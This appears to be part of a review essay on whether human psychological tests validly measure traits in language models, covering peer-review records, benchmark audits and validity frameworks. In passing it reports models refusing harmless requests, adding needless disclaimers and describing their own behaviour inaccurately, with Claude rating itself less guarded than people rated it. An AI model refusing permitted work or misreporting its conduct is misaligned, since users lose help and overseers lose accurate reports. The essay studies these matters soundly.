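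Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to rely less on human analogies, though they concede that these have been productive. They list five assumptions that they think have narrowed research, including that models should learn in human-like ways and that tests for people suit models. They describe alternatives to each assumption and recommend using them alongside approaches based on human analogies. The existence of these alternatives does not show that psychological vocabulary delayed them.

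Ibrahim and Cheng give the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user tells a model to work through a problem step by step, as a teacher might tell a pupil. This made models better at complex tasks. But they also cite a study in which examples made of random tokens helped about as much, and another in which a model worked with its internal vectors instead of words. The comparison with a pupil led researchers to a useful method, but it may be a poor explanation of why the method works.

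## How have reviewers judged the construct validity of these borrowings?

Critics such as Ibrahim and Cheng usually assess published work. Peer reviewers read a paper before publication, when they can still ask for another control or a more modest title, or recommend rejection. Some journals and conferences publish reviews, so anyone can check whether reviewers asked what a borrowed test measures. Other researchers have audited published papers by recording what evidence they give.

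Published reviews are not a random sample. The journal *Nature Human Behaviour* publishes them only if the authors agree. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, posts reviews even for papers it rejects, but it received 1,579 submissions for 2019 alone, according to shaohua0116's *ICLR2019 OpenReviewData*. The records of a few well-known papers on theory of mind, personality and curiosity can show what reviewers sometimes ask and how authors respond, but not how often reviewers ask it.

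### A theory-of-mind paper under review

The *Peer Review Information* that Nature Human Behaviour published with Strachan and colleagues' comparison of people and language models contains two rounds of reviews, the authors' replies and the editors' letters. Two of the three reviewers were experts on GPT models and one was an expert on theory of mind, and they disagreed widely. One GPT expert found the abstract too lukewarm and wanted it to say that the experiments "conclusively demonstrate" human-level theory of mind in GPT-4. The theory-of-mind expert recommended against publication.

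That reviewer found it uninformative that GPT-4 passed tests that had been in print for decades. Strachan and colleagues had also written new false-belief stories, but these kept the old plot, in which someone moves an object while another character is away. The reviewer tried a different plot, in which Anna puts concert tickets in the side pocket of her purse and leaves the purse with Beth. While Anna is away, Beth only thinks about taking the tickets out. Beth moves them to the front pocket after Anna has come back. GPT-4 said that Anna would look in the side pocket, which would be right for the standard story but is probably wrong here.

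The theory-of-mind expert also noticed that the correct answers were the same for every faux pas story, so a model that always gave those answers could pass. When the reviewer asked GPT-4 the test's opening question without any story, it nearly always answered yes.

The other GPT expert also had doubts about the faux pas test. The manuscript's example was a story about Uncle Tom and an apple pie, and this reviewer agreed with ChatGPT that it was unclear whether Tom knew what kind of pie it was. Strachan and colleagues found that only 78 percent of people gave the expected answer to this story, the second-lowest figure for any item. They made the paper clearer by using the story about Jill's curtains instead, which 92 percent of people answered as expected, but this did not improve the test. They also added results for every item.

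Other objections led to new experiments.

| What the reviewers objected to | What Strachan and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| The new false-belief stories kept the old plot. | They gave 15 altered stories to the models and to about 750 people. |
| A biased model could pass the faux pas test. | They wrote versions in which the speaker did know, or might have known. |
| Nobody can reliably repeat a study of closed models that keep changing. | They added three LLaMA 2 models, which anyone can download. |
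| The paper often described the models in human terms. | They revised the wording and defined "inference" as drawing conclusions from premises. |

The reviewers' request for a downloadable model was about replication, but it also exposed a problem with validity. LLaMA2-70B did better than people on the faux pas test, which made the authors suspect that it simply assumed the speaker didn't know. They replied that a habit of saying yes was unlikely to explain the GPT models' low scores, because those models almost never said that the speaker knew. But they accepted that the opposite habit could create "an illusion of understanding", and they designed the control that revealed it in LLaMA2-70B, which is the paper's best evidence and might not have been included without the reviewers.

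Strachan and colleagues defended the older tests as a dependable way to compare models with people, because the tests had been validated in people and had high reliability. The theory-of-mind expert replied that this made them good tests for four-year-olds, who have not read thousands of copies of them. A child who correctly answers 241 × 3728 can probably multiply, but a program whose training data contain the answer 10,000 times may only be repeating it.

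The reviewer is right, because nobody has shown measurement invariance between children and language models. But Strachan and colleagues were right to give the altered stories to people, who failed half of them. The reviewer answered that models did much worse than people, and that the paper had not examined whether both made the same kinds of mistake.

They also disagreed about what the models' failures meant. Strachan and colleagues suggested that a model might fail an altered story because it does not understand something physical, such as transparency. The reviewer pointed out that the original test needs physical knowledge too, since a model must know that Sally cannot see the marble move while she is outside the room. But a model could know this and still misunderstand a transparent box. Testing the physical knowledge separately, as Hu and colleagues later recommended, would have done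 more to settle the disagreement than either side's argument did.

In February 2024 the theory-of-mind expert praised the revisions but still opposed publication. The editors sent instructions for the final version with the same round of reviews, and later accepted the paper. Their decision was defensible, because the paper had improved a great deal and reviewers only advise. But the reviewers did not agree on what the tests measure, though a reader who sees the paper in a leading journal might assume they did.

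### Personality and curiosity papers

Changes to a paper's title between submission and publication can also be informative. Phillip Schoenegger submitted a paper titled "Can AI Understand Human Personality?", with a subtitle about comparing human experts and AI systems. According to its *Peer Review File*, three reviewers assessed it. It was published as "AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items".

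The published title would pass McDermott's renaming test, because anyone can compare predicted correlations with real ones, whereas "understand" suggests abilities that this comparison does not test. We can't tell from the change alone whether reviewers asked for it, since authors and editors also rewrite titles.

*Who is ChatGPT?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented PsychoBench, a set of 13 psychological questionnaires for language models. It covers personality, relationships, motivation and emotional abilities. ICLR 2024 accepted the paper as an oral presentation, which it grants to few papers. The conference slides, *On the Humanity of Conversational AI* (Huang, 2024), list wide use in clinical psychology and good reliability and validity among the reasons for choosing these questionnaires.

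Those are sensible reasons for choosing a questionnaire, but Strachan and colleagues offered the same kind of evidence for the older theory-of-mind tests. The scales' record with patients and volunteers cannot show that they measure anything in a model. One of the paper's authors worked at an institute of psychology, so the team had contact with the field.

The way a paper defines curiosity can keep reviewers from asking whether the construct is valid. The abstract of the large-scale study by Burda and colleagues, which ICLR accepted as a poster for 2019, defines curiosity as an intrinsic reward function that "uses prediction error as a reward signal". By this definition, any agent with this reward is curious. Reviewers can still check the code and the scores, but they have no separate construct to compare these with unless they reject the definition.

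The abstract of Burda and colleagues' August 2018 preprint opens with almost the same sentences, so review apparently did not change how the paper introduced its reward. Lipton and Steinhardt would call this a suggestive definition. It does no harm as long as later readers remember that "curiosity-driven" means only "rewarded for prediction error".

### An audit of 445 benchmarks

Audits can show how often papers have a given feature, but they don't record what reviewers said. In the largest, *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Searching the titles and abstracts for language model benchmarks left 2,189 papers. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts in machine learning and language processing kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

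For each paper, an expert recorded what phenomenon the benchmark was meant to measure, what task it used to measure it, how answers were scored, and what the paper claimed based on the scores. GSM8K, for example, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is a set of grade-school word problems, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer.

| What the paper did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
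|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Many of the definitions were disputed. Of the papers that gave a definition, 52.2 percent used one that is widely accepted, so about 41 percent of all the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522) had a widely accepted definition of their phenomenon. The standard for validity evidence was also fairly lenient. For instance, authors could meet it by suggesting that their design captured users' intentions better.

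The figures depend on the experts' judgement, so Bean and colleagues had 46 papers reviewed twice to check its consistency. Agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means the two reviewers gave the same answer about 76 percent of the time. Differences of a few percentage points between rows of the table therefore mean little, but inconsistent coding is unlikely to explain the low figure for statistical tests.

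All 445 papers had passed peer review at a leading conference, so reviewers let through about 207 benchmarks that had no evidence for construct validity. Some reviewers may have asked for this evidence and not received it. Because the audit left out rejected papers, it can't show whether such evidence improves a paper's chances of acceptance.

The audit is less suited to borrowed psychological constructs than to school mathematics. Bean and colleagues cite a benchmark based on established psychometric categories as an example of clear, widely accepted definitions. Psychologists may well agree on what a value or a trait is in people, but that agreement doesn't settle what the word means for a language model. A borrowed construct can therefore be rated as well defined just because psychologists defined it carefully for people.

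Human baselines raise the same problem. They help readers interpret a score, but comparing people and models directly requires measurement invariance, meaning that the test works the same way in both. Bean and colleagues don't list invariance among the kinds of validity on which they based their questions. A third of the benchmarks they audited included a human baseline, but they don't report how many of those checked for invariance.

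Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the phenomenon being measured, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose representative items, state the limits of reused data, check whether models have trained on the items, use statistics, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity.

Some of these would catch errors that can't be seen in the final score. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on it may not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

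Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as an example. They judge it a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics, though models have probably seen some of its questions in training. They are more doubtful about using its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general. They don't expect every benchmark to follow all eight of their recommendations, but suggest that authors publish the checklist in an appendix and explain whatever they skipped.

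### Audits of psychological tests for models

Some smaller reviews deal directly with tests borrowed from psychology. Löhn and colleagues (2024), in *Is Machine Psychology here?*, set out seven requirements for giving human psychological tests to language models and used them to assess 25 recent studies. They found that the studies lacked suitable methods for checking reliability and construct validity. Nobody knew how strongly the results were affected by irrelevant factors, such as models having already seen the test questions in training. Many of the studies were also impossible to reproduce.

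A year earlier, the theory-of-mind expert and one of the GPT experts had raised the last two problems about a single paper. Löhn and colleagues conclude that researchers need to redefine psychological constructs for language models instead of adopting the human versions. Their review covers 25 studies, which is enough to show that these problems recur but gives only a rough idea of how common they are.

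Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, checked models' answers to personality tests against six defining characteristics of personality. They found that the answers fully met none of the six, and concluded that the tests do not measure anything equivalent to human personality. This conclusion depends on which characteristics count as defining, and "fully" is a demanding standard. A model could fall short on all six and still have stable habits that a better test could measure.

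Riemer and colleagues argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they do not directly test whether a model adapts to a new partner. In human tests, testers expect a person to reason consistently across different questions about the same situation, so they treat a correct prediction of someone else's behavior as evidence that the person could also act on that prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that applying this expectation to models attributes a human quality to them. Their objection is narrower than Löhn and colleagues' because a benchmark could avoid it by measuring adaptation, without redefining theory of mind.

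### Lack of training, or the wrong incentives?

Reviewers may overlook construct validity because they never learned to look for it. The review record from *Nature Human Behaviour* partly supports this. The reviewer who knew the psychological research raised most of the objections about what the tests measured, while one of the two reviewers who knew GPT models considered the matter proved. But the other questioned the faux pas test after reading an item and disagreeing with the expected answer. Training in measurement makes such questions more likely, but reviewers can ask some without it.

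Reviewers may also know about the problem but have little reason to insist on a fix. ICLR's 2024 review form had fields for a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, and for scores on soundness, presentation, contribution, overall rating and the reviewer's confidence. A reviewer could raise construct validity under soundness, but no field was specifically about what a paper's scores measure. A new benchmark with a striking result can rate well on contribution whether or not anyone has validated it.

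Better evidence comes from the audit of benchmarks, which found that only 16 percent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Machine-learning researchers know these methods, so a lack of training in psychological measurement can't explain the omission. If reviewers regularly rejected papers without them, the figure would be much higher. Reviewers are probably just as tolerant of papers that don't establish construct validity, which takes more work and has no standard formula.

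Limited time also affects how reviewers judge construct validity. Zou and Thakkar (2025), in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, report that growing numbers of submissions are straining peer review, especially at AI conferences. ICLR tried to help in 2025 by giving reviewers optional suggestions for making their reviews more informative, clear and actionable. These goals are useful, but a request for one more baseline can meet all three without addressing what the benchmark measures.

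Mussgnug (2026), in *Interdisciplinary research*, gives a reason to doubt that adding a question about validity to conference forms would be enough, though it could help if incentives are the main problem. The article examines how researchers who apply AI to social problems have adopted validation methods from the social sciences. These methods address a real problem. For example, health systems have used the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needs, although costs also depend on insurance.

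Mussgnug's main example is AI in education. After critics urged developers to validate their measures of learning, many began to do so, partly to show that their field was legitimate. But they often focused on checks they could turn into statistical requirements and neglected harder questions, such as what learning means in a particular classroom. Mussgnug supports this account with commentaries from the field rather than a count of papers, so it is unclear how typical the pattern is.

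Something similar could happen with language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes checking the convergent and discriminant validity of benchmarks by correlating their scores. This would be an improvement, since only about a third of the papers in the large audit compared their benchmark with similar ones. However, Cronbach and Meehl wanted such correlations to be backed by a nomological network, a theory of how the construct relates to other constructs and to observations. If a conference asked only for the correlations, which are the easiest part to compute, researchers could supply them without the theory.

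Mussgnug blames the habit of treating applied AI as a field of its own. If developers of a program that predicts students' learning saw their work as educational science, they would already have to follow that field's standards and would not need to import them. This argument is persuasive for programs that measure people, but it helps less when a language model takes the test, because no established discipline has standards for measuring personality or theory of mind in a model.

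Established disciplines also make mistakes of this kind, as psychologists did when they relied on posed faces.

A conference could test which explanation matters more by adding a question to half of its review forms, such as "What is this score supposed to measure, and what evidence supports that?", and separately assigning a reviewer trained in measurement to half of the papers. If the question alone led ordinary reviewers to raise good objections, the form would be the main problem. If only the trained reviewers raised them, conferences would need to recruit more people like the theory-of-mind expert at *Nature Human Behaviour*, and editors would still have to decide what to do when such a reviewer says no.

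## How can one test whether a human construct fits a machine?

Reviewers need a standard for judging claims about what a score measures. Psychologists disagree about what that standard should be, and Freiesleben compares three of their accounts to see which suits language models. Suppose a company has written a questionnaire to measure how cautious its models are.

In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. By this standard, the company would have to find something inside a model that amounts to caution, then show that more of it produces higher scores.

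Cronbach and Meehl's nomological account requires the scores to fit a network of expected relations. The company would predict, for example, that models with higher caution scores ask before deleting files and refuse ambiguous requests more often, but don't know more history. It would then check whether the scores correlate in this way.

In Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from a score and how they use it. If the company used the questionnaire to choose a model for answering questions about medicines, it would need evidence that models with high scores give patients safer answers. It would also have to consider who would be harmed if it chose the wrong model. The same scores might be good enough for deciding which model to test next.

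Freiesleben prefers the nomological account. The causal account requires proof that an attribute such as reasoning exists inside a model, and Freiesleben's examples of what researchers have found there are much narrower, such as a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge or a way of adding numbers. The emotion vectors found in Claude are already broader than these examples. The inferential account avoids the need for such proof but gives researchers little help in working out what "reasoning" means.

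Freiesleben wants researchers to draw up the network before they write any test. For reasoning, they could start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported theory of human abilities. In this theory, reasoning combines narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or solving a syllogism, and people who reason well tend to have good working memory. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the scores, and check whether the correlations across many models match the theory. They can test a much larger network than psychologists can, because it is far easier to give a hundred tests to a model than to a person.

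Suppose the models that score best on reasoning benchmarks score poorly on working memory benchmarks. Either the benchmarks are bad or the human theory linking the two abilities does not apply to models, and researchers cannot tell which from the correlations alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because researchers are still learning to design them. That is sensible for now, but someone who always blamed the benchmarks would never discover that a construct doesn't fit models.

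Borsboom and colleagues object that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that a real causal structure would produce such correlations, so checking them is at least necessary. The causal account may be easier to satisfy for models than for people, because researchers can change a model's internal activity and repeat the test, while psychologists cannot increase a person's caution alone.

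### Repeat and reword

The easiest check is whether the score is consistent. This comes first because, as Lin (2025) explains in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. With a reliability of 0.40, the limit is √0.40 ≈ 0.63, even if the other measure is perfectly reliable.

Researchers start by giving the model the whole test many times, each time in a separate conversation. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) suggests continuing until the 95 percent margin of error is small enough, for instance 0.2 points on a five-point scale. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, that takes about (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.2)² = 24 runs. Repeated runs are still needed at a temperature of 0, because the answers can change, for example when a company updates the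 model without announcing it.

The next step is to change the wording while keeping the meaning. Lin describes a 2024 study by Takemoto in which GPT models seemed to have human-like moral preferences, such as saving more lives. When Oh and Demberg later relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed, which repeating the original wording would not have revealed.

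### Separate the trait from the method

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed checking convergent and discriminant validity together by measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. For example, researchers could measure caution and friendliness in many models, using a questionnaire for each trait and ratings of how the models behave in ordinary tasks.

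| | Caution, questionnaire | Friendliness, questionnaire | Caution, behaviour | Friendliness, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, questionnaire | – | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Friendliness, questionnaire | 0.70 | – | 0 | 0.15 |
| Caution, behaviour | 0.15 | 0 | – | 0.70 |
| Friendliness, behaviour | 0 | 0.15 | 0.70 | – |

One of Campbell and Fiske's rules is that one trait measured in two ways should correlate more strongly than two traits measured in the same way. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) restates this rule for ergonomic assessments. Here the opposite is true, since a model's caution score on the questionnaire accounts for 49 percent (0.70²) of the variation in its friendliness score on the same questionnaire, but only about 2 percent (0.15²) of the variation in how cautiously it behaves.

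To see how much of a score comes from the method, treat each score as

score = a × trait + b × method + noise

"Method" stands for anything that affects all the scores from one method. This might be a tendency to agree with every statement on the questionnaires, or a polite style that raters reward in the behaviour ratings whatever they are rating. Suppose all these quantities are on a standard scale and unrelated to each other. Two scores for the same trait from different methods then have only the trait in common, so their correlation is a². Two scores for different traits from the same method have only the method in common, so their correlation is b². This gives a² = 0.15 and b² = 0.70, which means the method produces 70 percent of the variation in the scores, the trait 15 percent, and noise the remaining 15 percent.

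Noise cannot explain why the two caution scores disagree. With 15 percent noise, the reliability is 0.85, so correcting for noise would raise their correlation only from 0.15 to 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.18. The table does not show which method is at fault, and both may be.

Real data can look much better than this. *EviDial* (2026) compares five procedures for judging whether nine symptoms of depression can be assessed. Judgements of the same symptom by different procedures had an average correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.31 for judgements of different symptoms by the same procedure. The paper rightly does not count this as confirming validity, because procedures that share a mistake will also agree with each other.

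*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gave workplace surveys to 37 language models. For each pair of scales, it calculated the ratio of the correlations between items from different scales to the correlations between items within the same scale. Researchers usually want this ratio to stay below 0.85. On average, the models exceeded that limit for 67 percent of the pairs, so their answers mostly failed to distinguish things that the surveys treat as different.

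### Does the test work the same way in people and models?

Anyone who wants to compare a model's score with a person's also needs measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues give the formal condition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X is the answer to an item, ξ is the trait, g is a group such as language models, and F is the distribution of answers. Under the condition, a person and a model with the same level of the trait must be equally likely to give any particular answer.

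Suppose people's answers to "I check my work" follow 1 + 0.5 × carefulness, while a model's follow 2 + 0.5 × carefulness because it tends to agree with statements. If a person and the model both have a carefulness level of 4, the person will answer 3 and the model will answer 4, so the model will wrongly look more careful.

Researchers test for invariance in stages. The items should form the same groups in people and models, which the Big Five items mostly failed to do. Each item should also depend on the trait equally strongly in both populations (the 0.5 in the example) and have the same baseline in both (the 1 and the 2). Lin requires all of this before anyone compares the average scores of people and models. For rating scales, the usual requirement is that people and models switch from one answer to the next at the same levels of the trait.

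Even a good match may be due to chance. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the models' grouping of items in a questionnaire about engagement at work matched the human grouping with an average score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Chance alone would produce an average of 0.76, and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. The average score for a questionnaire about work performance was slightly lower, at 0.83, but it is stronger evidence of a match because chance alone would produce an average of only 0.37.

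Invariance can also fail between models. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law would raise a model's average much more than extra training on chemistry, but it would be absurd to conclude that law makes a model more intelligent. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had four models answer a 44-item Big Five questionnaire as simulated people. When the models received demographic details about these people, any two models differed significantly on 16 to 22 of the items in how strongly the answer depended on the trait. Ranking these models by extraversion could therefore mean comparing different things.

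### Predict behaviour outside the test

A useful score should predict more than answers to similar questions. In one successful case that Lin reports, Ma and colleagues measured how positively or negatively models responded to 5,000 neutral words, and the scores correlated more than 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote. But both measures concern the tone of a model's language, so the scores predicted something similar to what they measured.

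Predictions about decisions are riskier. Zakazov and colleagues had models take part in simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an authority tells a participant to give someone electric shocks. Models told to be highly agreeable stopped obeying much earlier than models with no personality instruction. Lin presents this as a reversal of the expected relation between agreeableness and obedience. But agreeableness includes compassion as well as compliance, so the result also makes sense in human terms. Researchers need to say beforehand which of the two should have the stronger effect, because otherwise they can explain either outcome.

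A prediction is also weak evidence for a theory if it would probably come true even if the theory were false. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose designers say it measures intelligence because models that do well on it also do well on other benchmarks. Larger models generally do better, which would probably produce this correlation whatever IntelliBench measures, as with Kosinski's two kinds of false-belief task. Following the psychologist Paul Meehl, Sühr and colleagues want tests that put a theory in "grave danger" of failing.

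### Intervene on internal states

A score may predict behaviour only because something else affects both. Researchers can test for this by changing the internal state that supposedly underlies the trait. In the example with caution and friendliness, they could steer the models with an activation vector that seems to represent caution. If the vector does represent caution, both caution scores should rise and both friendliness scores should stay about the same. If both questionnaire scores rise and the behaviour does not change, the vector probably represents a way of answering questionnaires.

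Lin requires such interventions only for claims that a model works like the human mind. For claims about behaviour, Lin accepts less direct evidence, such as changing details of a prompt and checking whether the model responds to the ones that matter. This standard is practical because outsiders cannot alter the internal activity of many commercial models. Borsboom and colleagues would presumably find it too lenient, because it does not establish whether the attribute exists.

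Researchers can also change a model's training before testing it, whereas psychologists cannot equalise people's schooling before an intelligence test. If one model has been trained on a type of problem and another has not, Sühr and colleagues suggest giving both the same extra training on it before comparing them.

### Lessons from animal research

Psychologists have long known that animals can pass tests in unexpected ways. In the early twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans was responding to small movements that people made without noticing when he reached the right number of taps. Lin warns that a language model may similarly respond to regularities in the wording of a test. Researchers can check for this in a similar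 way, by changing the right answer while keeping the cue, as they did with the altered false-belief stories.

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough, a rule now called Morgan's canon. Watching the questioner is enough to explain Hans's correct answers. The rule is harder to apply to a language model, because it is often unclear which explanation is the lower one. A model might pass a thousand varied tests with one general ability or with a thousand memorised patterns. Each pattern is simpler than the ability, but the whole collection may not be. Morgan's canon is a good reason to test the lower explanation, but it cannot show that it is true.

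Researchers can also underestimate a machine. *Machine Psychology* recalls the distinction, associated with the linguist Noam Chomsky, between competence (what someone is able to do) and performance (what they do on a particular occasion). People who can add still make mistakes in easy sums, so a failed test may reflect the conditions of the test rather than a lack of competence. Lin mentions a critique of Shojaee and colleagues' study, which tested "reasoning" models on puzzles. According to the critique, some answers failed because they exceeded the permitted length, and models were marked as failing some puzzles that had no solution.

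The claim that the conditions caused a failure also needs testing, because someone who explained every failure this way could credit a model with any ability. Researchers could allow longer answers, remove the impossible puzzles and see whether the models then succeed.

### New tests or adapted ones?

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where nobody would take a reading of 0 to mean that the robot is dead. Psychologists developed these tests for a human population, and language models do not belong to it. Sühr and colleagues would instead look for ways that models differ from each other and build tests for those differences. Some of the resulting constructs might overlap with human ones, while others would be new.

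Lin would keep human constructs but adapt them and demand more evidence. Lin's dual-validity framework combines standards from psychological testing for what a score means with standards from experimental research for what caused a result. The amount of evidence required depends on the claim.

| Claim | Example | Main evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| The model is a useful tool. | It can sort messages by how anxious the writers sound. | Agreement with human judges on new messages |
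| The model shows a pattern of behaviour. | Its answers show an anxiety-like pattern. | Reliability, the expected grouping of items, and convergent and discriminant validity |
| The model simulates people. | Its answers resemble those of a particular population. | Also a match with that population's data, and invariance before comparing scores |
| The model explains human thinking. | Its anxious answers arise in the same way as a person's. | Also interventions on the model's internal states |

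To adapt conscientiousness, for example, Lin would drop self-discipline, which a model may not have, and look for well-organised answers and careful attention to instructions. Test items would describe situations instead of feelings and avoid the wording of published questionnaires. Lin also says researchers should start with a plain description such as "response-organization tendency", use "conscientiousness-analogous" only with an argument for the analogy, and use "conscientiousness" only after showing that the test measures the same thing in people and models.

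Neither proposal accepts a human test without checking it, and they differ mainly in where to start. Starting with a human construct provides predictions to test and a meaning that readers already know, but it may miss habits that people don't have, such as adding disclaimers to everything. Starting afresh avoids this but raises a problem that Sühr and colleagues leave open: nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them based on the same few.

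In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) built a new questionnaire for language models. Its 300 items covered behaviour typical of these models, such as refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five consistent groups, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras also had 151 people rate the models' responses to ordinary requests.

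The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with these ratings. For "guardedness", which is close to caution, the correlation was −0.14, even though the human ratings were more reliable for this trait than for any other. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Only wordiness showed a moderate correlation, 0.40, and with 25 models even that could be due to chance.

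Replacing the human constructs was therefore not enough, and the problem seems to be asking models to describe themselves. Using items about situations, as Lin prefers, may not solve this. Contreras also included such items, and the model ranking they produced was unrelated to the ranking from the direct statements (correlation −0.07).

Other researchers kept a human construct and changed the method. Lin reports that Ye and colleagues measured models' values from text the models wrote freely. The results largely matched the theory of psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged human values in a circle with compatible values side by side. This is evidence about how the values are structured, but it does not show that the scores predict behaviour, so the method might not have passed Contreras's test. To compare the proposals fairly, researchers could measure both human and AI-specific constructs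 by questionnaire and from free text, then see which scores best predict the same later behaviour.

People would have to rate at least some of that behaviour. In Contreras's study, ratings of how helpfully a model adapts to the user correlated 0.53 with the models' self-descriptions when other language models gave the ratings, and 0.18 when people did. A researcher relying on the AI judges alone would have concluded that this part of the questionnaire worked.
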